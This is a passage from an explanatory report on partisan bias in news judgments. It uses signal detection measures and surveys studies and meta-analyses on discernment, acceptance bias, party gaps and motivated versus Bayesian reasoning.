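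Gawronski and colleagues predicted that partisan bias would differ between the two tasks, for instance because people might keep quiet about true news that embarrasses their party. They found no support for this. The comparison is hard to interpret because c doesn't mean the same thing in the two tasks. For truth judgments, c is how true a headline must seem before someone judges it true. People deciding whether to share a headline may also consider whether it is interesting or likely to start an argument, so a high c can come from a dislike of posting about politics.

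After the correction for rates of zero, a participant who would share none of the 60 headlines has a d′ and an acceptance bias of exactly 0. The more such participants there are, the closer both averages move to 0, whatever those participants believe about the headlines. The low d′ for sharing therefore reflects what people pass on, and is not evidence that they couldn't tell which headlines were true.

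It also affects the result on congeniality. The test that found no effect on d′ pooled truth judgments with sharing decisions. The half of the sample making sharing decisions showed almost no discernment for either kind of headline, so it was unlikely to reveal a loss of discernment even if congeniality causes one in truth judgments. A separate test found no difference in the effect between the two tasks, but it had less power.

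### Combining 31 samples

One set of headlines can't settle the question. Pfänder and Altay, in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 303 effects from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. The true items were real news, and the false ones were mostly stories that fact-checkers had debunked. Only 31 samples, from 14 papers, bear on congeniality, because their participants judged both news that suited their politics and news that didn't. Pfänder and Altay call these items "concordant" and "discordant", which mean what this report calls congenial and uncongenial. Geers and colleagues used the same words with a different meaning.

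Pfänder and Altay worked with average ratings and not with individual verdicts, so they couldn't calculate d′ and c. They measured discernment as the difference between the mean ratings of true and false news. For the other quantity they defined a "skepticism bias". With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the error for true news is how far its average rating falls short of 1, and the error for false news is how far its average rating lies above 0. Scepticism is the first error minus the second:

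scepticism = (1 − mean rating of true news) − mean rating of false news

In one of their examples, participants accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news. They therefore wrongly reject 50% of true news and wrongly accept 20% of false news, and scepticism is the difference between these error rates, 30 percentage points. If they accept 80% of true news and 50% of false news instead, scepticism is −30 points, which means they err towards believing too much. Discernment, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is 30 points in both cases.

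This measure of scepticism resembles c. For yes-or-no verdicts it equals 1 − (H + FA), whereas c is −½[z(H) + z(FA)], so both rise when people accept less of everything and both are zero when misses and false alarms are equally common. When c isn't zero, though, scepticism also depends on discernment. Someone with a c of 0.5 has a scepticism of 0.38 if her d′ is 0, but 0.24 if her d′ is 2. With graded ratings, scepticism also depends on confidence, so a hesitant person who stays near the middle of the scale will score closer to zero than a confident person who leans the same way.

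The units also differ, because Pfänder and Altay divided both measures by the standard deviation of the ratings to make studies with different scales comparable. The invented judge from the first section has an acceptance bias of 0.59 measured in c, but a group of people who judged the way she does would show a scepticism difference of 0.89 between uncongenial and congenial claims.

In the 31 samples, scepticism was higher for uncongenial than for congenial news by 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.94). The 0.80 from Gawronski and colleagues' fourth experiment is in different units, so the similarity is a coincidence. Discernment was also better for uncongenial news, but by only 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.17), which is the opposite direction from what Batailler and colleagues found.

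The difference is unlikely to be a side effect of using average ratings. As the previous section explained, the gap between two averages tends to shrink as the threshold moves away from the point where the curves cross. People's thresholds were further from that point for uncongenial news, which should have made their discernment of it look worse, at least with yes-or-no verdicts, but it looked marginally better.

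Scepticism scores averaged −0.20 for congenial news (interval −0.42 to 0.01) and 0.58 for uncongenial news. Pfänder and Altay also infer from these scores that people are not gullible about news they agree with but are too sceptical of news they disagree with, and they recommend that interventions encourage openness to opposing views. The evidence for excessive scepticism is much better than the evidence against gullibility, because an interval that extends to −0.42 is compatible with a good deal of gullibility.

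Where the scores fall relative to zero also depends on which headlines the researchers chose. If people had rated every headline about a tenth of a standard deviation higher, both scores would have dropped by 0.19, to −0.39 and 0.39, and the same partisans would have looked as gullible about one side as they were sceptical about the other. Such a shift is plausible, because people erred towards believing too much in the three papers that took headlines from news outlets as they appeared, instead of picking out stories that fact-checkers had already debunked. The choice of headlines has less effect on the 0.78 difference between the scores, since making all headlines more believable lowers both.

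### Statements by politicians

The clearest sign of better discernment among congenial claims comes from Argentina. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023) asked 1,353 people who intended to vote for one of the country's two main coalitions to judge 30 statements by politicians. Half the statements were true according to the fact-checking organization Chequeado. A separate sample of 1,210 people later rated how well each statement fitted the views of each coalition's voters, so congeniality was a matter of degree.

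The study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the hypotheses and analysis plan before data collection. One hypothesis was that people would accept more statements that fitted their politics. The data strongly supported it, with an effect of 0.66 per standard deviation of congeniality. The effect on d′ was 0.08, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.11, but this result was exploratory because none of the four registered hypotheses concerned d′.

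These numbers need two adjustments before they can be compared with the others. First, the model as written codes true statements as 1 and false ones as 0, so 0.66 is the effect of congeniality on the acceptance of false statements. The effect for true statements is 0.74, and the average of the two, 0.70, corresponds to the threshold, c. Second, the effects on the threshold and d′ are per standard deviation of congeniality. In a design with equal numbers of congenial and uncongenial claims, the two kinds are two standard deviations apart, so the differences between them are about 1.40 in the threshold and 0.15 in d′.

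An acceptance bias of 1.40 is considerably larger than in the American headline studies. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 58, and some came from the comment sections of news websites, where strong views are common. They also saw the name and photograph of the politician who made each statement. Perez Santangelo and Solovey left out media outlets so that participants couldn't rely on them, but a politician is also a source, and many people accept or reject a statement because of who said it.

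Better discernment didn't necessarily make people more accurate. Suppose a person has a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold for statements of average congeniality, so she judges 69% of them correctly. For statements one standard deviation more congenial, her d′ rises to 1.08 but her threshold, c, falls to −0.70, and she judges only 66% correctly. Perez Santangelo and Solovey argue more generally that d′ limits how accurate a person can be, and that a shifted threshold can keep her further below that limit.

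The improvement in d′ might not be real either. Their model assumes that the bell curves for true and false statements are equally wide. If false statements varied about 11% more than true ones in how true they seemed, a shift in the threshold alone would move z(H) by 0.74 and z(FA) by 0.66, as they found, without any change in discernment. Yes-or-no verdicts can't rule this out. The same doubt applies to Batailler and colleagues' result, because Pennycook and Rand's participants rated too few headlines for the equal-width assumption to be checked at several cut-offs.

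### No difference found, or shown to be equal?

Pfänder and Altay write that people were "equally skilled" at discerning true from false among both kinds of news. A non-significant result doesn't establish this, because the data may be compatible with a sizeable difference as well as with none. To show that two quantities are equal for practical purposes, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter and then check that the confidence interval excludes anything larger.

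The intervals allow a rough check. In this table a negative difference means that people discern less well among congenial claims.

| | d′ or discernment, congenial minus uncongenial | 95% interval | Acceptance bias or scepticism difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gawronski and colleagues, Experiment 4** | 0.04 | about −0.07 to 0.14 | 0.80 |
| **Pfänder and Altay** | −0.08 | −0.17 to 0.01 | 0.78 |
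| **Perez Santangelo and Solovey** | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 | 1.40 |

The second row is in standard deviations of the ratings and the other two are in standard deviations of how true a claim seems, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. For the first row, Gawronski and colleagues give an interval for each average but not for the difference, so the interval in the table is an approximation that treats a person's two d′ scores as unrelated. If people who discern well among congenial headlines also do so among uncongenial ones, as seems likely, the true interval is narrower.

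The first experiment by Gawronski and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. The F for the difference in d′ was below 1, which means the difference was smaller than its standard error, so the 95% interval can't extend more than about three standard errors from zero. With 373 participants, that is about 0.15 standard deviations of the individual differences. The threshold effect was about 1.0 on the same scale. A true effect on discernment could have gone undetected, but it would have had to be less than a sixth the size of the threshold effect.

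Together, these results rule out a large average loss of discernment for political news. The most pessimistic value in the table, −0.17, is about 15% of the average discernment of 1.12 that Pfänder and Altay found across all their studies. Someone who considers a loss of that size negligible can treat discernment as equal, but the evidence doesn't rule out a loss of 5% or more.

Small absolute differences can also matter more when discernment is already poor. In the fourth experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, d′ was about 0.56, so a loss of 0.07 would be an eighth of the total. None of these studies set in advance how large a difference would have to be to count. The preregistered hypotheses in Gawronski and colleagues' first experiment were about how truth judgments differ from sharing decisions.

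Chance is unlikely to explain why the last two rows disagree, since one interval lies entirely above zero and the other almost entirely below it. They concern different countries and materials, and unequal widths could account for the positive result. The effect may also really vary. A partisan might know her own party's record well enough to recognize false praise, but know so little about the other party that she has to guess. On another topic, the reverse could be true. Such differences could average out to near zero over many topics even if they aren't zero on any single topic. The interval around an average of 31 samples is little help in predicting how a particular judge would do on a particular subject.

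### Claims outside political news

Discernment has been less stable with other material. In experiments on COVID-19 vaccines, it varied with people's prior attitude to the vaccines. This result compares groups of people, whereas the comparison so far has been between claims that suit or don't suit the same person. A group that had read more reliable information about vaccines would discern better among both pro-vaccine and anti-vaccine claims, even if congeniality had no effect. A loss caused by congeniality would appear as a crossover, in which each group discerns worse among the claims that favour its own view.

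If one group knows less, information about vaccines could help it judge claims on both sides. But if both groups stop telling true from false whenever they like a claim, more information may not be enough, and it would make sense to have people with opposing views check each other's judgments.

A study published in July 2026 found that people were worse at detecting slanted wording in statements that suited their side. This is closer to the loss of discernment described at the start of this section, but detecting slant is not the same task as judging truth. A statement can be accurate and still use loaded words, so a person who misses the slant may be right to believe the claim.

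Signal detection theory applies to this task in the same way, with slanted statements as the signal and neutrally worded ones as the noise. A lower detection rate for statements people agree with could mean that they are worse at telling slanted from neutral wording in those statements, or that they need stronger evidence before calling them slanted. In the second case, they would also have fewer false alarms on neutral statements they agree with, and d′ could stay the same.

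## Does one party tell true from false better than the other?

On average, people tell true from false about equally well among claims that suit their politics and claims that don't. That finding compares each person with herself, so one party could still do better than the other on both kinds of claim. In American studies, Democrats usually score higher than Republicans, but it is harder to say how much of their lead is due to the people judging and how much to the claims researchers chose.

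### The size of the gap

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled 256,337 verdicts on headlines by 11,561 Democrats and Republicans from 31 American experiments. They used a single mixed-effects model to estimate discernment and the general readiness to call headlines true, and how both varied with party, age, gender, education, analytical thinking and congeniality.

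Participants were right about 68.5% of the true headlines and 67.2% of the false ones, and average d′ was 1.19. (The two percentages alone would give a d′ of 0.93. The model's figure is higher because it allows for differences between people and between headlines.)

In these experiments, Republicans' discernment, measured by d′, was 0.42 lower than Democrats', with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.32 to 0.51. For judges with neutral thresholds, that difference corresponds to about seven percentage points of accuracy on a balanced set. But participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 0.60 higher than those recruited through another platform, Lucid. That gap is larger than the one between the parties, so some of the party gap could come from which Democrats and which Republicans sign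 up for studies.

Congeniality raised people's readiness to call a headline true by 0.29 (interval 0.22 to 0.37), but its effect on d′ was not credibly different from zero (0.10, interval −0.01 to 0.20). Sultan and colleagues scored congeniality on a graded scale, so the 0.29 isn't directly comparable with the acceptance biases in the previous section. They found no credible difference between the parties in the effect of congeniality.

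This fits an earlier meta-analysis, *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018), of 51 experiments in which people evaluated otherwise identical information that either supported or challenged their politics. It did not find consistently more bias among conservatives than among liberals. Psychologists still disagree about how to interpret that result.

One study with a more realistic mix of news even found more bias on the left. Each participant rated eight items drawn at random from a pool of 80, according to PsyPost's *Liberals are more truth discerning than conservatives* (2023). *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* reports that people in the middle of a seven-point ideology scale believed true items 0.86 points more than false ones. This difference shrank by 0.09 points with each step to the right, and the effect of congeniality shrank by 0.14. The second result is less certain because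 the estimate for false items alone was similar but not significant. Both results are also differences between mean ratings, which depend partly on where people set their thresholds.

### Which claims go viral

Researchers' choice of topics can make one party look worse at telling true from false. Much of the older evidence was about climate change, weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and Barack Obama's birthplace, all subjects on which prominent Republicans had made misleading statements.

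In *Conservatives’ susceptibility to political misperceptions*, Garrett and Bond (2021) took their topics from social media instead. Every two weeks from January to June 2019, they used a monitoring service to find 20 of the most viral political stories, 10 true and 10 false. They turned these into short statements, which a panel of Americans judged the following week. The panel had 1,204 adults, according to Ohio State University's *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021). Mechanical Turk workers rated which side each statement favoured.

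Garrett and Bond measured discernment on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is guessing. More conservative participants scored lower, and the estimate for strong conservatives was closer to 0.5 than to the estimate for strong liberals. Conservatives were also readier to call statements true in general. But the statements themselves had a pronounced slant:

| | Favoured the left | Favoured the right |
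|---|---|---|
| **True statements** | 65.0% | 10.0% |
| **False statements** | 23.3% | 45.8% |

The remaining statements favoured neither side. With this mix, favouring one's own side helped liberals and hurt conservatives.

Scores did depend on how many of the truths and falsehoods benefited a participant's party. When the share of truths that benefit the party rises from 10% to 90%, an average participant's predicted score rises from 0.63 to 0.77. The same increase in the share of falsehoods that benefit the party lowers the score from 0.71 to 0.60. Applied to the percentages in the table, these two effects alone would put a Democrat about 0.13 ahead of an otherwise identical Republican. Garrett's summary for Ohio State University also described conservatives as being at a disadvantage.

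The slant didn't account for the whole gap, because ideology still strongly predicted discernment after Garrett and Bond controlled for the slant. They also compared each participant's discernment across fortnights. Strong liberals' discernment improved more than strong conservatives' when more of the truths helped their side, and worsened more when more of the falsehoods did. If most viral falsehoods helped the left, the liberal lead would presumably shrink.

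### Equal bias, unequal accuracy

People who judge equally well can score differently because of the mix of claims they are given. Suppose a liberal and a conservative both behave like the invented judge from the first section. When a claim suits their own side, they accept it 80% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. When it doesn't, those rates fall to 60% and 20%. Both judge the same 100 true claims, half favouring each side, and the same 100 false claims, of which 80 favour the right.

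| | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| **True claims accepted** | 70 | 70 |
| **False claims accepted** | 24 | 36 |
| **Correct verdicts** | 73% | 67% |
| **d′, all claims together** | 1.23 | 0.88 |

The conservative accepts 32 of the 80 false claims that suit her and 4 of the 20 that don't. The liberal accepts 8 of the 20 that suit her and 16 of the 80 that don't. If we calculate their scores separately for congenial and uncongenial claims, the two people have the same d′ (1.09) and the same acceptance bias (0.59). The gap between them appears only when we pool all the claims.

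With the percentages from Garrett and Bond's study, and neutral thresholds for claims that favour neither side, the same two judges would get 74% and 66% right. Their d′ scores would be 1.29 and 0.84, a difference of 0.45.

That is about the size of the party gap Sultan and colleagues found, but slanted headlines are probably not the main explanation for their gap. Their model included congeniality, so it compares Democrats and Republicans on headlines that suit their politics equally well. However, the adjustment depends on how accurately congeniality was measured, and they had to fill in some missing data because not every study had recorded every factor.

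### Balancing the claims

Researchers can also remove the slant from the test itself. In *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023) asked 500 Americans to judge 140 headlines on topics in the news within a year of August 2022. Of the 70 false headlines, 54 favoured Republicans, and 39 of the 70 true ones favoured Democrats.

Democrats did clearly better on this full set. The reported F statistic implies a gap in d′ of about 0.6, and the average d′ was 1.82. Dobbs and colleagues then repeated the analysis on 64 headlines, with 16 true and 16 false ones favouring each party. The full set had only 16 false headlines favouring Democrats, so they kept all of those and dropped 38 of the 54 false ones favouring Republicans.

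The gap narrowed to about 0.4. Some of the narrowing may be purely statistical, because having fewer headlines limits how high a score can go. Democrats were ahead by about 0.5 on headlines that favoured Republicans and by about 0.3 on headlines that favoured Democrats. In both sets, strong Democrats told true from false better than weak Democrats, but strong Republicans did worse than weak Republicans. Dobbs and colleagues suggest that strong partisans of both parties follow more news, but that Democrats get it from a wider range of sources.

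Acceptance bias in the balanced set was small. Republicans' threshold for pro-Republican headlines was about 0.17 lower than Democrats', while the parties' thresholds for pro-Democratic headlines differed by about 0.06, which was not significant. The average acceptance bias was therefore about 0.11, compared with 0.80 in Gawronski and colleagues' fourth experiment. The choice of headlines probably explains much of the difference. Gawronski and colleagues used only clearly partisan headlines, whereas the two groups in the balanced set averaged less than one point apart on a scale of political favourability.

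In the study by Dobbs and colleagues, both Democrats and Republicans were stricter about pro-Democratic headlines than about pro-Republican ones. The researchers suggested that Democrats' strictness toward their own side's headlines doesn't fit traditional accounts of motivated reasoning, but those headlines may simply have been harder to believe.

Statements can also differ in how easy they are to judge. Geers and colleagues reanalysed Garrett and Bond's panel and found that people on the left discerned better among uncongenial statements, while people on the right mostly discerned better among congenial ones. In both cases, these are the statements that favour the right. The simplest explanation is that truths and falsehoods were easier to tell apart among those statements, and that congeniality had little to do with it.

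A balanced set of claims is better for comparing the judges. But it is a poor guide to how many falsehoods people believe in daily life, because to build one, researchers have to leave out many of the falsehoods that favour one party or search harder for those that favour the other. Claims sampled from social media better represent what people see there, but a judge's score then also depends on what was circulating at the time. Even Garrett and Bond's sample was only partly realistic, because half its stories were false, whereas most of the news people see is true.

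### Do partisans know when they are right?

Poor discernment does less harm if people are unsure of the verdicts they get wrong. To measure how well confidence tracks accuracy, researchers ask participants how confident they are in each verdict. They then calculate the d′ that would produce a participant's observed link between confidence and correctness if she used all her information when rating her confidence, and divide it by her actual d′. A ratio of 1 means that her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones as well as her discernment allows. Someone who is often wrong can still score 1 if she tends to be less confident when she is wrong.

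The average in Dobbs and colleagues' study was 0.86. The parties did not differ significantly on the full set of headlines, but Republicans did slightly better than Democrats on the balanced set. Geers and colleagues found much the same overall result in Garrett and Bond's panel. They had decided in advance to treat anything from 0.9 to 1.1 as practically equal to 1. Their model gave a 99.9% probability that the average was in that range, and neither party was credibly worse.

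Geers and colleagues did find a difference for discordant statements, where a person's partisan leaning pushes them towards the wrong answer. On these statements, confidence became a poorer guide to accuracy for people on the right but not for people on the left. The pattern appeared in 11 of the 12 analyses they considered. If it holds up, Republicans as a group are about as self-aware as Democrats overall, but less so in the cases where doubt would help them most. Dobbs and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because they compared insight by which party a headline favoured without also considering whether it was true.

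### Who decides what is true?

All these comparisons depend on how claims are labeled true or false. Sultan and colleagues note that researchers mostly take false headlines from fact-checking organizations such as Snopes and true ones from mainstream news outlets. *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* describes a 2012 election survey that used eight claims, four about each candidate, that fact-checkers and major news organizations considered clearly false. A Republican who distrusts these organizations could object that the party gap only measures how much people agree with them.

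Wrong labels don't automatically create a gap between the parties. Suppose that 5 of 50 pro-Republican claims labelled false are really true. A Republican with the invented judge's habits accepts 4 of those 5 and 18 of the other 45, so her false-alarm rate for these claims is 44% instead of 40%. A Democrat with the same habits accepts 3 of the 5 and 9 of the 45, so her rate is 24% instead of 20%. The errors make both look worse by four points. A gap appears only if the mislabelled claims divide the parties more sharply than other claims with the same slant. That is quite possible, because people often disagree most about claims that are difficult to label.

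*Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?* (Gehle, Schemer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the label given to one claim can matter. The researchers asked people in 19 countries to rate ten claims about the war in Ukraine on a five-point scale, from certainly false to certainly true. They scored the claim that Russia was committing genocide as false, and listed it as "false/not verified". An unverified claim may still be true, and whether a campaign of killing amounts to genocide is partly a legal question. Participants gave this claim an average rating of 3.79, the second highest of the ten.

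People rated true anti-Russian claims about 0.5 points higher than false ones when the genocide claim is counted as false, and about 1.2 points higher when it is left out. One disputed label among five anti-Russian claims therefore cuts apparent discernment by more than half, and lowers it most for the people most critical of Russia.

There are several replies to the objection about labels. Republicans agree with the labels most of the time. The figures from Dobbs and colleagues imply that Republicans' average d′ on the full set was about 1.5, which would be hard to explain if they rejected the fact-checkers' standards wholesale. Sultan and colleagues also found that people discerned better when headlines appeared with their source, and that this helped Republicans more than Democrats. If Republicans simply disbelieved mainstream outlets, seeing the source should have made them reject more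 true headlines. (They may have used the source to guess which headlines the researchers would count as true, but then they at least knew what the labels would be.)

Researchers could also have people from both parties label the claims and keep only the ones they agree on. Neither side could then easily blame the results on the labels, but this would exclude the most contested claims, which are often of most interest.

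The objection probably casts more doubt on the size of the party gap in discernment than on its existence. It threatens the finding of acceptance bias less, because we don't need to know whether a headline is true to see that Republicans accept it more often than Democrats do.

### Evidence from outside the United States

Sultan and colleagues, Garrett and Bond, and Dobbs and colleagues all studied Americans. Gehle and colleagues studied 19,037 people in 19 countries, about 1,000 per country and most of them in Europe. They measured attitudes to the war before participants saw the claims, but didn't compare political parties.

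Those attitudes mattered far more for acceptance than for discernment. With other factors held constant, people with the most pro-Russian attitudes had a 0.65 lower threshold for accepting pro-Russian claims than people with the least pro-Russian attitudes, and a 0.38 higher threshold for accepting anti-Russian claims. Their AUC was 0.04 lower, where the average was 0.615. Under the standard model, that is a loss of about 0.15 in d′, compared with a change of about 1.0 in acceptance bias.

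These results suggest that a large acceptance bias alongside a small difference in discernment is not unique to American party politics. But they rest on only ten claims about one war, including the disputed one about genocide, and they can't show whether left-wing or right-wing voters discern better in any of the 19 countries. In PsyPost's *Conservatives exhibit greater metacognitive inefficiency, study finds*, Geers said future research could examine whether the link he found between politics and insight also holds outside the United States.

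The party gap probably varies between countries. If it depends partly on which falsehoods circulate and where partisans get their news, it should be smaller, or even reversed, where the popular falsehoods favour the left. None of the studies described here tests that prediction.

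## Is it irrational to accept congenial claims more readily?

Supporters of both American parties accept congenial claims more readily than uncongenial ones. This may be irrational, but the difference alone doesn't prove it. We would expect the same difference from people who are protecting their beliefs and from people who only want to be right but think their own side's claims are more often true.

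According to the motivational explanation, people's wishes affect their judgment, because accepting a claim that flatters their party feels good and accepting a damaging one feels like a threat. According to the Bayesian explanation, named after the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, wishes play no part. Someone who has good reason to think a senator is honest should be slow to believe that he took a bribe, just as she should be slow to believe a report of snow in July. The study *Reasoning about climate change* describes such doubt as reasonable when a report contradicts much of what a person knows, because an unreliable source may then be more likely than a mistake in everything she knew before.

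### The threshold that gives the most correct verdicts

Suppose a judge wants as many correct verdicts as possible. Before she considers a claim, she thinks that a share p of claims of that kind are true. This is her prior probability. Let x be how true the claim then seems to her, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves. At that point the curve for true claims is e^(d′x) times as high as the curve for false ones, so by Bayes' rule the odds that the claim is true are

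odds = p/(1 − p) × e^(d′x)

She should call the claim true when these odds are above 1. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the threshold that maximises her accuracy:

c* = ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′

The best threshold is zero when p is 50%, and it becomes more lenient as p rises. Because d′ is in the denominator, someone who can barely tell true from false should rely more on her prior.

The invented judge from the first section has a d′ of 1.09 and thresholds of −0.29 for congenial claims and +0.29 for uncongenial ones. These thresholds are optimal if she thinks that 58% of congenial claims and 42% of uncongenial claims are true, which is a moderate difference. The average scores in the fourth experiment by Gawronski and colleagues require an even smaller difference. Because d′ was only about 0.56, priors of about 53% and 42% would produce the acceptance bias of 0.80.

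If the judge's priors are right, her bias slightly raises her accuracy, from 70.8% with a neutral threshold for every claim to 71.6%. In a balanced set, the same bias slightly lowers her accuracy. A participant who doesn't know that the researchers balanced the set has no particular reason to assume that it is balanced.

The formula also implies that, among people with the same priors, those who discern less well should show more acceptance bias. Gawronski and colleagues found no relationship between discernment and acceptance bias. This is some evidence that people don't set their thresholds optimally, but it is weak because people who discern better may also know more about politics and hold stronger priors.

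### Consistent with Bayes' rule, but not necessarily justified

Any thresholds are optimal under some set of priors, as long as the judge's d′ is above zero. A judge with the same d′ and thresholds of ±2 would accept 93% of false congenial claims, but she too would be a perfect Bayesian if her priors were 90% for congenial claims and 10% for uncongenial ones. Bayes' rule restricts how people revise their beliefs but puts very little restriction on their priors.

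A Democrat and a Republican can therefore both follow the rule while each assumes that 58% of their own side's claims and 42% of the other side's are true. They can't both be right about the same set of claims. In Garrett and Bond's sample of viral political stories, about 74% of the statements that favoured the left were true, against 18% of those that favoured the right. A liberal with these priors would have been too cautious in favouring her own side, and a conservative would have had things backwards. (Half the stories were false by design, so the percentages themselves don't describe the news in general.)

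Democrats and Republicans both have a partial defence: they follow different media, so each group may have a sound prior for the claims it usually meets. Their mistake would then be to apply that prior to headlines that a psychologist selected.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far the judge has treated all mistakes as equally bad. Let C_FA be the cost of accepting a false claim and C_M the cost of rejecting a true one. The threshold that minimises her expected cost is

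c* = (ln[(1 − p)/p] + ln[C_FA/C_M])/d′

If the invented judge starts with a prior of 50% for both kinds of claim, her thresholds are optimal if she thinks rejecting a true congenial claim is 1.38 times as bad as accepting a false one, and accepting a false uncongenial claim is 1.38 times as bad as rejecting a true one. She would then call a congenial claim true once she thought it 42% likely to be true, but an uncongenial claim only once she thought it 58% likely.

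It can be sensible to treat one kind of mistake as worse than another. A parent who hears a rumour that a toy is dangerous may take it away even if the rumour is probably false, because ignoring a true warning would be worse. But people may also reject a claim because it would be embarrassing to admit that their own party lied, which is close to what psychologists mean by motivated reasoning.

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, develops this into a model in which the mind first estimates how probable each hypothesis is and then unconsciously adopts the one with the highest expected value. In one of his examples, a person thinks climate change is only 20% likely to be real. Believing in it is worth 10 to them if it is real and 2 if it isn't, so the expected value of believing in it is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If believing that it is a hoax has an expected value of 2, they will believe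 in climate change. This may be a rational choice given what they stand to gain, but it leaves them convinced of something that their own evidence makes improbable.

### Why verdicts alone can't separate the explanations

In the last formula, the prior and the costs are added together, and we can infer only their total from the judge's verdicts. A wish for the claim to be true can add to the same total. In the model in Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2022), a motivated person acts as if she had received an extra piece of evidence for the conclusion she likes. If this adds 0.32 to her log odds, it has the same effect as raising her prior from 50% to 58%.

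*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) generalises the point. In Little's model, every person with directional motives has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", someone without such motives but with different priors who reaches identical beliefs whatever the evidence. Researchers therefore can't detect motivated reasoning by comparing how partisans respond to information. They also can't rule it out by showing that a Bayesian could have responded in the same way, so the 58% and 42% don't show that the invented judge is free of it.

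Many classic experiments change more than the participant's motivation. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common designs. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary whether its conclusion suits the participant's politics. In the other, they vary which party endorses the same information. An uncongenial conclusion may also fit the participant's existing beliefs less well, and the other party may seem less trustworthy. The experiments in the meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues compared responses to matched information in much the same way. They are good evidence that both sides treat uncongenial information differently, but not that people do so because of what they want to be true.

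One remedy is to measure people's prior beliefs and control for them, as Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) did with a nationally representative American sample in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. Participants interpreted a table of numbers more accurately when the result suited their politics, even after the researchers controlled for prior beliefs. That somewhat favours the motivational explanation, but survey measures of belief are rough, and unmeasured differences in belief could still account for the result.

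Lilley and Wheaton (2024) compared how people revise their beliefs when they learn a fact and when they consider the same information as a hypothetical, which they argue gives people less reason to defend themselves. According to Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, people in the study revised their beliefs less in response to the real information, especially when it was unfavourable.

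Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that only an experiment that manipulates the motives themselves can settle the question, and that nobody has yet run one cleanly.

### Thaler's experiment on trust in news

Thaler designed a task in which people's priors shouldn't matter, without trying to change their motives. In June 2018 he recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk. Of the 987 who passed his attention checks, 897 preferred one party to the other.

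One question gave the American murder and manslaughter rate for 2008, 54 per million, and asked what it was in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below, which is the median of their beliefs. They then saw a message that the answer was above or below their guess. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which, and estimated the chance that it was True News. The scoring rewarded them for stating their real estimate.

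If a Republican guesses 60, she may then read that the answer is greater. True News would send this message if the rate was above 60, and Fake News would send it if the rate was below 60. By her own account, each has a 50% chance. Both sources were therefore equally likely to send the message, so she can't learn from it which one did. The same is true of a message that the answer is less than 60. If she were convinced that crime had soared under Obama, she would have guessed 80 instead, and the message would have compared the answer with 80. Her guess already reflects her opinions, so they give her no reason to trust one message more than the other.

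People rated messages favouring their party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than unfavourable ones, with a standard error of 0.6. The effect was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics. It was about 4 points for someone who rated the two parties equally and about 14 for someone who rated them as far apart as possible. Estimates for messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between those for favourable and unfavourable messages. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with a new sample and confirmed the main results.

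This is the strongest evidence here for the motivational explanation. If wishes also shifted people's beliefs about Gawronski and colleagues' headlines by 9 points, they would produce an acceptance bias of about 0.67, most of the 0.80 in the fourth experiment. This comparison is rough, because Thaler's participants had almost no other information, which may have left more room for wishful thinking than a headline does.

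The argument depends on each guess being the person's real median, and a small error would undermine it. Suppose people privately thought there was a 54.5% chance that the answer lay on their party's side of their guess. If both sources were equally likely, a perfect Bayesian would show the whole 9-point effect.

Thaler tested several ways in which this or another misunderstanding might have arisen:

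- People may have given their average expectation instead of their median. The two differ only if their beliefs are lopsided, and the effect was similar when the guess lay exactly halfway between the upper and lower bounds they had also given.
- They may have wanted to make a political statement. But they could already have done that with their first guess, and those who gave a second guess were still more willing to follow a message that favoured their party.
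- They may have taken "Fake News" to mean a source that is only sometimes wrong, which would not change what a Bayesian should do. If they took it to mean a source hostile to their party, they should have learned more from favourable messages than from unfavourable ones they trusted equally. Thaler found no clear sign of this, though he can't rule out that some people read it that way.

The most awkward possibility for Thaler's theory is that people guess quickly at first, and any message might prompt them to think again and reach a more partisan opinion. Thaler replies that people spent about as long on favourable messages as on unfavourable ones (14.6 and 14.8 seconds). But we would also expect this if both kinds of message made them reconsider. He acknowledges that this alternative overlaps with his own theory, since people's wishes may start to affect their judgment only when they see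 the second screen.

### Does it matter when people learn their party's position?

Little and Nunnari accept that designs like Thaler's give a clear test, but object that political information rarely takes this form. They instead used another property of Bayesian reasoning, that the order in which people receive information shouldn't affect their final beliefs. If party loyalty distorts how people read arguments, an endorsement should have more effect when they see it before the arguments than after.

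Their first study used real American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. An endorsement from a participant's own party affected voting intentions more than twice as much as an argument in favour, but it had no more effect when it came first than when it came later. This is consistent with people treating their party's view as useful information about a policy. However, participants already expected their party to endorse the propositions they liked. If they had guessed its position before reading anything, the order would have made little difference even if their reasoning was motivated.

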